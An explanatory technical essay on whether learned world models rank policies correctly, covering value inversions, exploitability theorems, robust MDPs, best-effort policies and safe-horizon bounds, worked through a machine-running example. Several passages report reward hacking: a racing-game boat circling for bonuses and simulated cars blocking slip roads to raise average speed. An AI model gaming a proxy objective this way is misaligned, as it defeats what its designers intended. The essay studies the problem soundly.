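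A defender of regret can answer that the offer is a real opportunity, and that refusing it would lose 3 or more if p were 0.8. Regan and Boutilier similarly see an advantage in penalising a policy only when another policy would have done better under the same conditions. The dependence on other options is also limited. Puppe and Schlag show that minimax regret satisfies a weaker form of row adjunction, under which a new option cannot change the order of the others unless it is the single best option under some model. The owner would therefore still have run the machine hot if the offer had been 4 or less at p = 0.8 and nothing at p = 0.95.

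## What does it mean for a model to rank policies correctly?

An owner choosing between running the machine hot and running it cool only needs to know which is better, not how much either is worth. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* bases a safety criterion for world models on this idea. World models are transition models that AI systems learn from data and then use for planning or for training policies. A world model meets the criterion if it never gives one policy a strictly higher value than another when the first policy's value is strictly lower in the real environment.

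### Exploitable pairs

Fix the states, actions, rewards, discount factor and starting distribution, and let Π be the set of policies under consideration. Two transition models P and P̂ are exploitable relative to Π if Π contains policies π and π′ with

V(π, P) > V(π′, P) and V(π′, P̂) > V(π, P̂)

A disagreement of this kind is called a value inversion. If no two policies in Π produce one, the pair of models is unexploitable. P is usually the real environment and P̂ the learned model, but the definition is symmetric in the two.

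A pair of models is unexploitable if the two are equivalent on Π, meaning that they put its policies in the same order, ties included. A pair is also unexploitable if either model is trivial on Π, meaning that it gives every policy there the same value, because an inversion requires a strict inequality in both models. But a trivial model can't help the owner choose a policy. If the owner's model has p = 5/6, all policies look equally good, so the owner might run the machine hot. If p is really 0.8, that earns 3.57, when running cool would have earned 4. The definition doesn't count this loss as exploitation.

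Researchers had described policies as "exploiting" errors in learned models since at least the 1990s, but without a formal definition. World models are usually judged by how accurately they predict and how well the resulting policy performs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* argues that these measures can miss the failure that matters for planning, because a model with small prediction errors may still rank policies incorrectly.

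The paper's criterion, exploitability, is ordinal, while worst-case value is cardinal. Solving a robust MDP also gives a policy and a guaranteed value, whereas exploitability is a relation between two models and a set of policies and doesn't identify which policy to choose.

### The machine's two camps

Let x be the probability of running the machine hot at each step. Its value is then

V(x) = (0.4 + 0.6x) / (0.1 + 0.9(1 − p)x)

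The numerator is the average reward per step while the machine works, and 1 divided by the denominator is the discounted number of steps it works. The slope of V has the same sign as p − 5/6 for every x, so V rises with x if p is above 5/6 and falls if p is below it.

| p | Always cool (x = 0) | Half and half (x = 0.5) | Always hot (x = 1) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 5.71 | 6.90 | more hot is better |
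| 0.9 | 4 | 4.83 | 5.26 | more hot is better |
| 0.85 | 4 | 4.18 | 4.26 | more hot is better |
| 5/6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | all tied |
| 0.8 | 4 | 3.68 | 3.57 | less hot is better |
| 0.7 | 4 | 2.98 | 2.70 | less hot is better |

Two models rank every pair of policies the same way if their values of p are on the same side of 5/6, and the opposite way if they are on different sides. The size of the error in p hardly matters to the ranking. If the true p is 0.85 and the model uses 0.99, the owner expects 9.17 from running hot and gets 4.26, but the model still ranks every pair correctly. If the true p is 0.84 and the model uses 0.83, the forecast is almost right, but the whole ranking is reversed.

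### Reward hacking

The definition adapts an earlier one for faulty rewards. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the one people care about. In one well-known failure, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course. They call the proxy and the true reward hackable if some policy is strictly better than another under the proxy and strictly worse under the true reward. Reward hacking therefore involves two reward functions and one transition model, while model exploitation involves two transition models and one reward function.

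In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 per room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two has a higher true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen is unhackable. When it gives one set of rooms a higher reward than another, the difference is at least 1. The kitchen can offset that by at most 1, so the true reward of the set the proxy favors is at worst tied with the other's, never lower.

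This holds only while the robot has eight fixed options. If it can randomise, the proxy can rank two policies in the wrong order. It gives 0.5 to cleaning the attic half the time and 0 to always cleaning the kitchen, but the true rewards are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem shows that the same thing happens in every MDP. If a policy set contains an open subset, any two non-trivial reward functions on it are either equivalent or hackable. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy that gives every action a positive probability, along with every policy whose probabilities are nearly the same. For the machine, any interval of values of x is such a set.

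### Why the earlier proof doesn't carry over

The proof for rewards represents each policy by its visit counts, the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum, over all states and actions, of the visit count times the reward, so value is linear in the rewards.

If we treat the visit counts as coordinates, each policy is a point, and the policies with equal value under a given reward function lie on a flat surface. Two reward functions each have such a surface through any given policy. If the two surfaces cross there, they divide the nearby space into wedges, and some wedges contain points that are better than that policy under one reward function and worse under the other. An open set of policies around the crossing contains points in every wedge, so there is an inversion. Avoiding an inversion therefore requires the surfaces to coincide. Because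 they are flat, they then coincide everywhere, and the two reward functions tie exactly the same policies.

A change in the rewards leaves each policy's point where it was, but a change in the transition model moves it. For the machine, let h be the number of hot steps and c the number of cool ones, both discounted. Every policy satisfies

(1 − 0.9p)h + 0.1c = 1

which is a straight line. One end is always at 10 cool steps and no hot ones. The other is at 5.26 hot steps for p = 0.9 and at 3.57 for p = 0.8. Two reward functions rank the points of one line, while two transition models put the policies on different lines, so there is no shared space in which to compare flat surfaces.

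A policy is the same rule under both models, so they share the space of action probabilities. Value is not linear in these probabilities, just as it is not linear in the transition probabilities. Surfaces of equal value are therefore generally curved, and two such surfaces, one from each model, might coincide near one policy and separate further away.

For policies with memory, a simpler argument from Skalse and colleagues does carry over. If two non-trivial models have no inversion, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. We can mix these two policies by tossing a weighted coin once at the start, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Under each model, the value of the mixture rises linearly with λ, so any other policy π has the same value as the mixture for some λ. If the two models gave different values of λ for π, a mixture with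 λ between them would be better than π under one model and worse under the other, which would be an inversion. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so both models rank policies by the same λ.

A stationary policy's actions can't depend on the result of an earlier coin toss. For p = 0.9, an owner who tosses a fair coin once gets 4.63, the average of 5.26 and 4, but one who tosses it at every step gets 4.83. The theorem therefore needed a new proof for stationary policies.

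### Why inversions are almost unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that on any policy set containing an open subset, two non-trivial transition models either rank all the policies in the same order or are exploitable. The proof starts from the fact that a stationary policy's value is a rational function (one polynomial divided by another) of its action probabilities. The formula for V(x) above is a simple case. In general, the Bellman equations for a fixed policy are linear in the state values, so Cramer's rule gives their solution as a ratio of determinants.

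The proof then compares gradients. A value function's gradient at a policy is the direction in which small changes to the action probabilities raise the value fastest. There are three possibilities for the gradients of the two models:

- They lie along different lines. Some small change to the policy then raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. The policies before and after the change are an inversion.
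- They point in opposite directions. A small step along either gradient has the same effect.
- They point in the same direction at every policy in the open subset where neither is zero.

An inversion can be avoided only in the last case, where the proof shows that the models must be equivalent. The value functions are rational, so a relation between their gradients that holds throughout a small region also holds outside it. The gradients therefore point the same way at every policy that gives all actions a positive probability, though the ratio of their lengths may vary between policies.

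Next, suppose two policies have equal value under the first model. Within a single model, value is linear in visit counts, so the policies with a given value form a convex set and hence a connected one. This means we can move from one policy to the other while keeping the first model's value constant. Along this path, the first model's gradient has no component in the direction of travel. The second model's gradient points the same way as the first's, so the second value also stays constant. Policies tied under one model are therefore tied under the other, and since the gradients agree in sign, a higher value under one always means a higher value under the other. The result extends by continuity to policies that never take some of the actions.

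It follows that a model with no inversions in even a tiny open region of policies has none anywhere, as long as neither model is trivial.

The machine example makes such agreement look more common than it is. Its policies differ in only one number, so the two gradients always lie along the same line, and half the time they point the same way. The example of equivalent models in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also uses policies that differ in only one number, the probability of taking the first action, which is the same in all three states.

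Suppose instead there are two machines, A and B, and a coin toss at the start decides which one the owner gets. A policy now consists of two probabilities, x for running A hot and y for running B hot. The true value of p is 0.9 for both machines, but the learned model has 0.95 for A and 0.9 for B.

| Policy | True value | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hot on both | 5.26 | 6.08 |
| Hot on A, cool on B | 4.63 | 5.45 |
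| Cool on A, hot on B | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Half and half on A, cool on B | 4.41 | 4.86 |
| Cool on both | 4 | 4 |

The model correctly ranks the best policy first and hot running as better on either machine. But it ranks the fourth policy above the third by 0.23, when the third is actually better by 0.22.

The inversion arises because the model's gradient differs from the true one. At x = y = 0.5, the true value rises at a rate of 0.57 in both x and y, while the model's value rises at 1.40 in x and 0.57 in y. Lowering x by 0.01 and raising y by 0.02 therefore increases the true value by about 0.006 but decreases the model's value by about 0.003.

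No other wrong estimate of A's survival rate would do better. How the slope in x changes with x depends on A's exact survival probability, and the same goes for y and B. Two models rank all these policies alike only if they are identical, unless one machine has p = 5/6 in both models or one of the models is trivial.

### Good policies and nearly deterministic ones

The inversions also occur among good and consistent policies of the kind a competent learning algorithm might produce. This follows from two corollaries, which Skalse and colleagues first proved for rewards. For any ε > 0, the set of policies whose value is within ε of the best contains an open subset, so the theorem applies to it. The same is true, for any δ < 1, of the set of policies that take some action with probability at least δ in every state.

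The first corollary is less worrying than it sounds if "best" refers to the real environment. Two policies within ε of the true optimum differ by at most ε in true value, so an inversion between them loses at most ε. But someone planning in a learned model knows only which policies are near-optimal in the model, and the true values of those policies may be far apart. The second corollary has no such limit. It covers algorithms that act almost deterministically but occasionally explore with a random action.

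### Finite sets of policies

The theorem does not apply to a finite set, such as the set of all deterministic stationary policies in a finite MDP. The two-machine example has four such policies, and the model above inverts no pair of them. Its ranking differs from the true one only in placing "hot on A, cool on B" above "cool on A, hot on B", two policies with equal true value. So the model is unexploitable on this set without being trivial or equivalent to the truth, which cannot happen on a set with an open subset.

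Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies and any reward function, there is another reward function that is non-trivial, not equivalent to the first, and unhackable with respect to it. Their proof gradually changes the original reward function into its negative, which reverses every preference. A strict preference must become a tie before it reverses, and the reward function at the first such tie has the required properties. In the robot example, lowering the kitchen's reward from 1 creates the first tie at 0. Below 0, leaving the kitchen dirty ranks above cleaning it.

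*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, all the ties occur at once, and the reward function at that moment is trivial. The machine is an example, since its policies' visit counts all lie on one line for any given p.

Even with this correction, the theorem has no counterpart for transition models. The paper's counterexample has two states, each with one action that pays 1 and one that pays nothing, and the process is equally likely to start in either state. One policy always takes the paying action, another never does, and a third takes it only in the first state. Wherever the actions lead, the first policy earns the maximum and the second earns nothing. The third is always strictly between them because it earns at the start in one state but not in the other. All transition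 models therefore rank the three policies the same way, so no non-equivalent model exists.

Every model in the counterexample ranks the policies correctly, however inaccurate it is, although the abstract calls the result unfortunate and says that the conditions which guarantee unhackability have no counterpart "that precludes exploitation". The counterexample shows only that a different ordering without inversions isn't guaranteed to exist. This is probably because transition models, unlike rewards, can't be negated, so there is no guarantee that some model will reverse a given preference. The more practical gap is that there is no known simple test for whether two models are exploitable on a finite set. The paper leaves this question open and expresses doubt that such a test exists.

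### Rankings in practice

When there are only a few policies to compare, one can run each in both the real environment and the model and compare the results. Developers of world models for robots increasingly do this. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) treats agreement between policies' success rates in the real environment and in the model as the main target, and uses the correlation between the two resulting policy rankings as a key measure.

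*PrimeSim* (2026) reports that its new model correctly ranks eight robot-control policies with success rates from 29.3% to 85.0%, each run from the same 300 starting positions. The model's estimates of those rates are off by 2.8 percentage points on average. A rival video model, fine-tuned for the same tasks, misorders several policies and underestimates the best one's success rate by 18.3 points. The true success rates come from a conventional simulator, not a physical robot, and the policies were chosen to differ clearly in competence, which makes them easier to rank.

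Ranking eight policies perfectly is weak evidence that a model will rank a ninth correctly. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

A model can rank policies correctly without estimating their values accurately. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, start from the identity that expresses a policy's value error as a discounted sum of one-step errors. Subtracting one policy's identity from another's shows that the error in the gap between their values is the difference between their value errors. If the model undervalues both policies by the same amount, the gap is exact. For a true p of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.9, the model overvalues running hot by 1.69 and values running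 cool correctly. The difference in errors is larger than the predicted gap of 1.26, so the model ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

One study tested 45 trained policies on each of two simulated movement tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between modelled and real returns was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker. If there were no ties, about 19 of the 990 pairs of policies were in the wrong order for the cheetah, and about 99 for the walker. Some of these errors may be due to noise, because the real returns were estimated by averaging over 50 runs.

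Policies from the same training run were expected to be the easiest to rank, because they visit similar states and so share the model's errors, which should cancel when the policies are compared. On the walker, as expected, the model inverted the ranking in 4.4% of pairs from the same run and 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. On the cheetah, however, the errors cancelled least between policies from the same run.

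### Do trivial inversions matter?

By the strict definition, both of these models are exploitable on the policies tested, and so is a model that misorders a single pair by a tiny margin. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes this yes-or-no notion as restrictive and says that small, rare inversions are unlikely to matter for safety in practice. Skalse and colleagues likewise call their definition "arguably too strict".

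An inversion can matter little because little value is at stake. When the true p is 0.84 and the model's p is 0.83, the owner runs the machine cool and gets 4 instead of 4.10. The number of inversions doesn't measure the loss, because every pair of policies is inverted both here and when the true p is 0.7 and the model's p is 0.95, where the owner loses a third of the available value.

A ranking error can also be trivial because the search for a good policy would never come across it. Skalse and colleagues see this as the main problem with a symmetric definition, which counts a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward against the proxy just as much as the reverse. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change. They make an exception for simple behaviours with low proxy reward and high true reward. An agent may show these early in training,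 when they make the proxy look trustworthy, and then abandon them as optimisation continues.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) go further in *Correlated Proxies* and call the 2022 definition "clearly too restrictive", arguing that only a rescaled version of the true reward would satisfy it. That overstates the result, which requires an open subset of policies. Finite sets can allow other proxies, as the robot's eight options show.

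Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. A proxy has to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as cars behave normally. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised average speed, the automated cars blocked the slip roads to keep motorway traffic flowing freely, and the true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. This definition excludes inversions that optimisation would never reach, but it depends on the choice of base policy and covers faulty rewards, not faulty transition models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions correlation measures as one way to refine its own criterion, and proposes a relaxed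 version that excludes inversions up to a chosen size.

The objection weakens the theorem as a warning about any particular model, because if almost every learned model is exploitable, a user learns very little from being told that theirs is. The theorem is more useful as a limit on guarantees. Nobody can show that an imperfect model ranks a rich set of policies correctly, except in the rare case of exact equivalence, so a guarantee has to restrict the policies or tolerate some inversions.

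Some inversions are large. Ariq and Ahmad took ten policies for each task, trained them further inside the frozen model, and reported inversion rates of 30% for the cheetah and 20% for the walker. One cheetah policy's real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while its return in the model rose from 371.6 to 372.9. On average, however, the extra training lowered both modelled and real returns, so the policies were not systematically exploiting flaws in the model.

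## When do a value guarantee and a correct ranking come apart?

A policy's guarantee can hold even if the ranking used to select the policy is wrong, and a ranking can be right even if the values it is based on are far off. The rows below show every combination for the machine. In each row, the owner runs it hot or cool, whichever looks better given what they assume about p. An owner who assumes an interval for p compares worst-case values.

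| Assumption about p | True p | Choice | Forecast or guarantee | Actual value | Ranking of hot and cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.9 | hot | at least 4.26 | 5.26 | correct |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 0.9 | cool | at least 4 | 4 | reversed |
| exactly 0.99 | 0.84 | hot | 9.17 | 4.10 | correct |
| exactly 0.84 | 0.83 | hot | 4.10 | 3.95 | reversed |

In the second row, the interval contains the true p, so the guarantee holds and the owner gets 4. Running hot would have earned 5.26, but the guarantee covers only the chosen policy and does not measure this loss. By duality, the owner is in effect planning for p = 0.8. That model and the true one are an exploitable pair, so a robust planner can rely on a model that reverses the true ranking while the guarantee still holds.

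The model in the third row overestimates the value of running hot by about 5.1 but still ranks it correctly. The error in the fourth row is only 0.15, but it leads to a wrong choice that lowers the value by 0.05.

Whether a ranking is correct also depends on which other options are available. Suppose a dealer offers 5 for the working machine at the start. The model with p = 0.99 ranks running hot above selling, although running hot really earns 4.10, and it makes the same mistake at every price between 4.10 and 9.17. The model in the fourth row misranks the two options only at prices between 3.95 and 4.10. The error in a policy's value therefore equals the width of the range of prices at which the model misranks selling against that policy. This error matters to an owner deciding whether to sell, but not to one choosing only between running hot and running cool.

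### Ranking policies over an uncertainty set

Exploitability compares two models, while a robust MDP has a whole set of them. One way to extend the test is to ask whether all the models in the set agree. Call π unanimously at least as good as π′ if

V(π, P) ≥ V(π′, P) for every P in U

Economists have compared this rule with max-min. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) describe a decision maker with two rankings. The first covers choices she can convince others are right, and the second covers choices others cannot convince her are wrong. In their model, the first ranking is unanimous, so one act ranks at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior. They credit this rule to Bewley. The second ranking compares the acts' minimum expected utilities over the priors, as a robust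 MDP does with policies.

An owner who knows only that p is between 0.8 and 0.95 can defend running cool, because nobody can show p is above 5/6. But the owner could not convince a colleague who believes p is 0.9.

If policy π is at least as good as π′ under every model in the uncertainty set, its worst-case value is at least as high as that of π′. Under the model where π has its lowest value, the value of π′ is no higher, and the worst-case value of π′ cannot exceed its value under that model. If the set is closed and π is strictly better under every model in it, the worst-case value of π is strictly higher.

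The unanimous rule leaves many pairs unranked. Max-min fills these gaps, and when a policy is worth more than a sure amount under some models and less under others, it ranks the sure amount higher. Running cool is worth 4 for certain, so running hot ranks above it only if hot is worth more than 4 under every model in the set. The owner in the second row therefore runs cool, although hot is better over more than three quarters of the interval.

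When which of two policies is better depends on the model in the uncertainty set U, any strict ranking of them is wrong for at least one model. For example, if p ranges from 0.8 to 0.95, ranking hot above cool is wrong when p is below 5/6, and ranking cool above hot is wrong when p is above 5/6. Only a tie avoids reversing the correct order for some model, but it doesn't help the owner choose between the policies.

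Inversions are almost unavoidable on rich sets of policies, so a planner usually can't expect one complete ranking to be correct whichever model in the uncertainty set is true.

*A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that "optimal policy" also has no clear meaning when the probabilities are intervals. It instead defines a pessimistic optimal policy, which maximises the worst-case value, and an optimistic optimal policy, which maximises the optimistic value.

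*Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013), which first appeared in 1997, describes the range from a policy's worst-case value to its optimistic value as a window. If one policy's worst-case value is higher than another's optimistic value, the first policy is better under every model in the set.

For p from 0.85 to 0.95, the value of running hot ranges from 4.26 to 6.90. Running cool is always worth 4, so hot is better throughout this interval. But the ranges of two policies can overlap even when the same policy is better in every model. Tossing a coin between hot and cool at every step has a value between 4.18 and 5.71, which overlaps with hot's range, yet hot is better for every p in the interval.

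To detect this kind of agreement, we must value both policies under the same model and find the smallest difference between their values across the uncertainty set. A state-by-state calculation could use p = 0.85 for one policy and p = 0.95 for the other, the same problem that makes regret hard to compute. The window test also allows this mismatch, so it is safe but misses some comparisons on which all models agree.

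### When policies tie in the worst case

When one policy is at least as good as another under every model in the uncertainty set, worst-case value never reverses their ranking, but it can make them tie. Suppose p lies between 5/6 and 0.95. Every policy is worth 4 at p = 5/6 and at least 4 at higher values, so every policy has a worst-case value of 4. Robust value iteration may then return "always cool", even though running hot would never earn less and could earn up to 6.90.

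Because policies can tie in this way, there isn't always a single optimal robust policy. *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes* calls its pessimistic optimal policy unique, but in general that is true only if a further rule breaks ties.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2026) supplies such a rule. A policy π strictly dominates π′ if it is at least as good under every model in the uncertainty set and strictly better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. Faella introduced the idea in game theory in 2009 as a weaker goal than a winning strategy.

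One example has two states, and only the second gives a reward, of 1 per step. From the first state, one action reaches the second with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. If ξ is 0, neither action reaches the second state, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 from the first state. For any positive ξ, the second action is better, so only the policy that always takes it is best-effort. At ξ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, that policy has a value of 6.21 from the first state, compared with 4.50 for always taking the first action.

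Being best-effort is a weak requirement by itself. For p from 0.8 to 0.95, hot, cool and every fixed mixture of the two are best-effort, because a larger share of hot steps raises the value when p is above 5/6 and lowers it when p is below 5/6. Abate and colleagues therefore look for a policy that is both robust and best-effort. They use best-effort only to choose among the policies with the highest worst-case value, so the guarantee stays the same.

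In a 2025 preprint, Abate and colleagues prove that when the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, the case they study, there is always a robust policy that no other policy strictly dominates. They use Zorn's lemma, which gives conditions under which an ordering has a maximal element. A more direct argument gives some weight to every part of the uncertainty set and takes a robust policy with the highest weighted average value. Any policy that strictly dominated it would also be robust and would have a higher average, which is impossible. A planner with a suitable posterior distribution over models could therefore break ties between robust policies by average value, but finding the policy with the best average is hard in general.

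Abate and colleagues avoid averaging. Their main test is that a robust policy is best-effort if, under at least one model, it is strictly better than every other robust policy. No robust rival can dominate it, because each rival does worse under that model. A non-robust policy can't dominate it either, because under its own worst model that policy earns less than the robust policy's guarantee. The algorithm applies this test first and goes on to finer comparisons if ties remain:

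1. Find all the robust policies. If there is only one, return it.
2. Keep those with the highest best-case value over the uncertainty set. If only one is left, return it.
3. Take any remaining policy and find its worst model P₁ and its best model P₂. Keep the policies with the highest value under P₁, then, among these, those with the highest value under P₂.
4. In each state, move the probabilities slightly from P₁ towards P₂, and keep the actions that make the value rise fastest.
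5. If several policies are still left, keep the actions for which the value rises most slowly on reaching P₂. Return any remaining policy.

Steps 4 and 5 follow from the ties in step 3. If two policies have the same value at P₁, the one whose value rises faster there is better just after P₁. If they also have the same value at P₂, the one whose value rises more slowly at P₂ is better just before P₂. When the machine's p ranges from 5/6 to 0.95, the algorithm stops at step 2 because hot has the highest value at p = 0.95.

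The preprint explains why no further steps are needed. If only one state's probabilities change, along a straight line, a policy's value in that state is a ratio of two linear functions. Two such ratios with equal values and slopes at both ends are equal along the whole line. The proof extends this result to the whole set of possible probabilities, but only if the line passes through the interior of that set in each state. The algorithm as printed doesn't check this condition.

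Step 2 favours the policy with the highest best-case value, which a planner may not want. Suppose two robust policies are both worth 0 in the worst case. The first is worth 1 under the nominal model and 10 in the best case, while the second is worth 9 in both. Neither dominates the other, but step 2 picks the first. The published theorem allows other pairs of models in place of the worst and best ones, so this choice isn't required. A planner who trusts the nominal model can break ties by nominal value instead. If one policy is strictly best on that measure, the main test shows that it is best-effort.

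Abate and colleagues tested the method on a slippery grid, where the aim is to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. Each direction has two actions. One has a fixed chance of slipping, and the other's chance may be lower but is never higher. Both have the same worst case, but only the second is best-effort. They solved the problem with PRISM, a standard program for verifying probabilistic systems, and varied the order in which the actions were listed.

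| States | Best-effort action listed | States with best-effort choice, PRISM alone | With a best-case pass | Time, PRISM alone (seconds) | Time, with the pass (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | last | 21.9% | 100% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 100 | first | 89.9% | 100% | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | last | 21.2% | 100% | 48.9 | 54.4 |
| 10,000 | first | 85.4% | 100% | 51.0 | 56.5 |

The policy that PRISM returns depends heavily on the order of the actions in the input. The best-case pass, step 2 of the algorithm, removes this dependence. On s-rectangular grids of 900 states, the pass raised the running time of the paper's own program from about 164 to 274 seconds. Comparing slopes instead raised it only to about 172 seconds, although the worst-case bound on that step's running time grows with the fourth power of the number of states.

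These experiments show that the method works when there are ties, but not how often ties occur, because the grid was designed to have a tie in every direction. Exact ties seem most likely when the uncertainty set is so large that nature can reduce many policies to the same minimum, as in the two-state example. Elsewhere, a small change in the set can break a tie. If the interval for the machine starts at 0.83 instead of 5/6, running hot has a worst-case value of 3.95, and running cool becomes the only robust policy. The algorithm then returns cool at step 1, although hot may still be worth up to 6.90. Abate and colleagues suggest relaxing the rule to include policies whose worst-case value is within ε of the best, which would help here but slightly lower the guarantee.

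### How large can an inversion be?

A tolerance can also make the ranking test less strict. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models P and P̂ ε-exploitable if there are policies π and π′ with

V(π, P) − V(π′, P) > ε and V(π′, P̂) − V(π, P̂) > ε

Setting ε to 0 gives the original definition. Hot is better than cool by 1.26 when p = 0.9 but worse by 0.43 when p = 0.8, so the two models are ε-exploitable for every ε below 0.43. No other pair of policies gives a higher threshold, because under each model one of these two policies is the best and the other is the worst.

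The definition is a poor measure of what the owner can lose, because it requires both gaps to exceed ε. The tolerance therefore limits only the smaller gap, and a model that rates two choices almost equally can still lead the owner to a much worse one. Suppose the true p is 0.95 and the model's p is 0.83. Under the model, cool is better by only 0.05, so the pair is not ε-exploitable for ε = 0.05. But an owner who follows the model gets 4 instead of 6.90.

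The paper then asks how accurate a model has to be to rule out inversions above a given size. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest amount of probability that the model misplaces for any state-action pair, which is half the sum of absolute differences. Write h for the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). Rewritten with h and δ, the tight simulation lemma of Lobel and Parr limits the error in any policy's value, if the rewards are correct, to

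B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

Now suppose two models are ε-exploitable. Adding the two inequalities in the definition and regrouping the terms by policy gives

[ V(π, P) − V(π, P̂) ] + [ V(π′, P̂) − V(π′, P) ] > 2ε

Each bracket is the error in one policy's value, so neither can exceed B. Their sum is at most 2B, which means that B must be greater than ε. So if B is at most ε, the two models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies.

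Setting B equal to ε and multiplying out gives a quadratic equation in h. Its positive root is the safe horizon:

H(ε, δ) = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

No inversion above the tolerance ε is possible if the effective horizon is at most H. H grows without limit as δ approaches 0 and falls to 1 + ε as δ approaches 1, where a small ε allows little more than single-step planning. For rewards between a and b, the tolerance must be multiplied by b − a.

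| Model error δ | Inversions ruled out at h = 10 | Inversions ruled out at h = 100 | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 4.74 | above 90.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.01 | above 0.83 | above 49.7 | 11 |
| 0.001 | above 0.09 | above 9.0 | 32.6 |

The machine has γ = 0.9, so h is 10, and the models with p = 0.9 and p = 0.8 differ by δ = 0.1. The formula therefore rules out only inversions above 4.74, which is nearly half the highest value any policy could have, while the actual inversion is 0.43.

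The bound is loose for three reasons. First, it allows an error of 4.74 in the value of running hot, which is the gap between a machine that never breaks and one with p = 0.9, but the actual error is 1.69. Second, it allows the same error for running cool, whose value both models have right. The brackets therefore add up to 1.69 instead of 9.47, and no inversion can exceed half of that, 0.85. Third, the total is split unequally into gaps of 1.26 and 0.43, and the size of the inversion is the smaller gap.

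*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the formula is tight, meaning that it cannot be improved without such knowledge of the problem. The proof uses a machine with two settings that both earn 1 per step. In one model, the first setting never breaks the machine and the second breaks it with probability 0.1 at each step. In the other model, the settings are swapped. In each model, the safe setting is worth 10 and the other 5.26, so the models' values for each setting differ by 4.74, with opposite signs for the two settings.

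The paper also gives a rule that is easier to remember. No inversion larger than ε can occur if the effective horizon h is shorter than √(ε/δ), so the largest possible inversion grows roughly with h²δ. At γ = 0.9, h²δ is 100δ, or 10 for the machine. The rule then excludes no inversions, because no policy can be worth more than 10. The paper compares both bounds with the actual inversions in four pairs of three-state models.

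| Relation between the two models | δ | Actual inversion | Safe-horizon bound | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is trivial | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 | 40 |
| Equivalent | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 | 14 |
| Exploitable | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 | 81 |
| Exploitable | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 | 64 |

The simple rule exceeds the highest possible value in every row. It is useful only when δ is well below 1/h, which is 0.1 here. The safe-horizon bound is always below 10, but it doesn't distinguish the harmless pairs from the exploitable ones either, because it depends only on δ and h.

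The formula assumes that the model has the rewards exactly right. If the rewards may be wrong by up to e, Lobel and Parr's full bound is

B = h − (1 − e)h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

The two-bracket argument also works for this B. For h = 10 and δ = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in the rewards raises the limit from 4.74 to 5.26.

The condition B ≤ ε also bounds the loss from following the model's best policy, although the paper doesn't use it for this. That loss is at most the sum of two value errors, so it cannot exceed 2ε. The definition of ε-exploitability alone does not imply this bound, as the example with p = 0.95 and 0.83 showed.

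Suppose every model in U is within δ of the nominal one. By the same bound, moving from the nominal model to any other model in U changes each policy's value by at most B. If π's nominal value exceeds that of π′ by more than B, then π also has the higher worst-case value, because its worst case is still above the nominal value of π′. If the nominal gap is more than 2B, π has the higher value under every model in U.

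For p between 0.89 and 0.91, with 0.9 as the nominal value, δ is 0.01 and B is 0.83. The nominal gap between hot and cool is 1.26, which is enough to show that hot also has the higher worst-case value. The gap is smaller than the 1.65 needed to show that hot is better for every p in the interval, but hot is still better for all of them because the whole interval is above 5/6. Choosing by worst-case value can therefore differ from choosing by the correct ranking only when the gap between the policies is small relative to the possible error in their values.

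A planner can also reduce B by shortening the horizon. To rule out inversions above 0.43 with δ = 0.1, the effective horizon must be at most 2.8 steps, which means lowering γ from 0.9 to about 0.64. At that discount factor, the models with p = 0.9 and p = 0.8 give the same ranking, with hot first. Their rankings match for any γ below 0.88.

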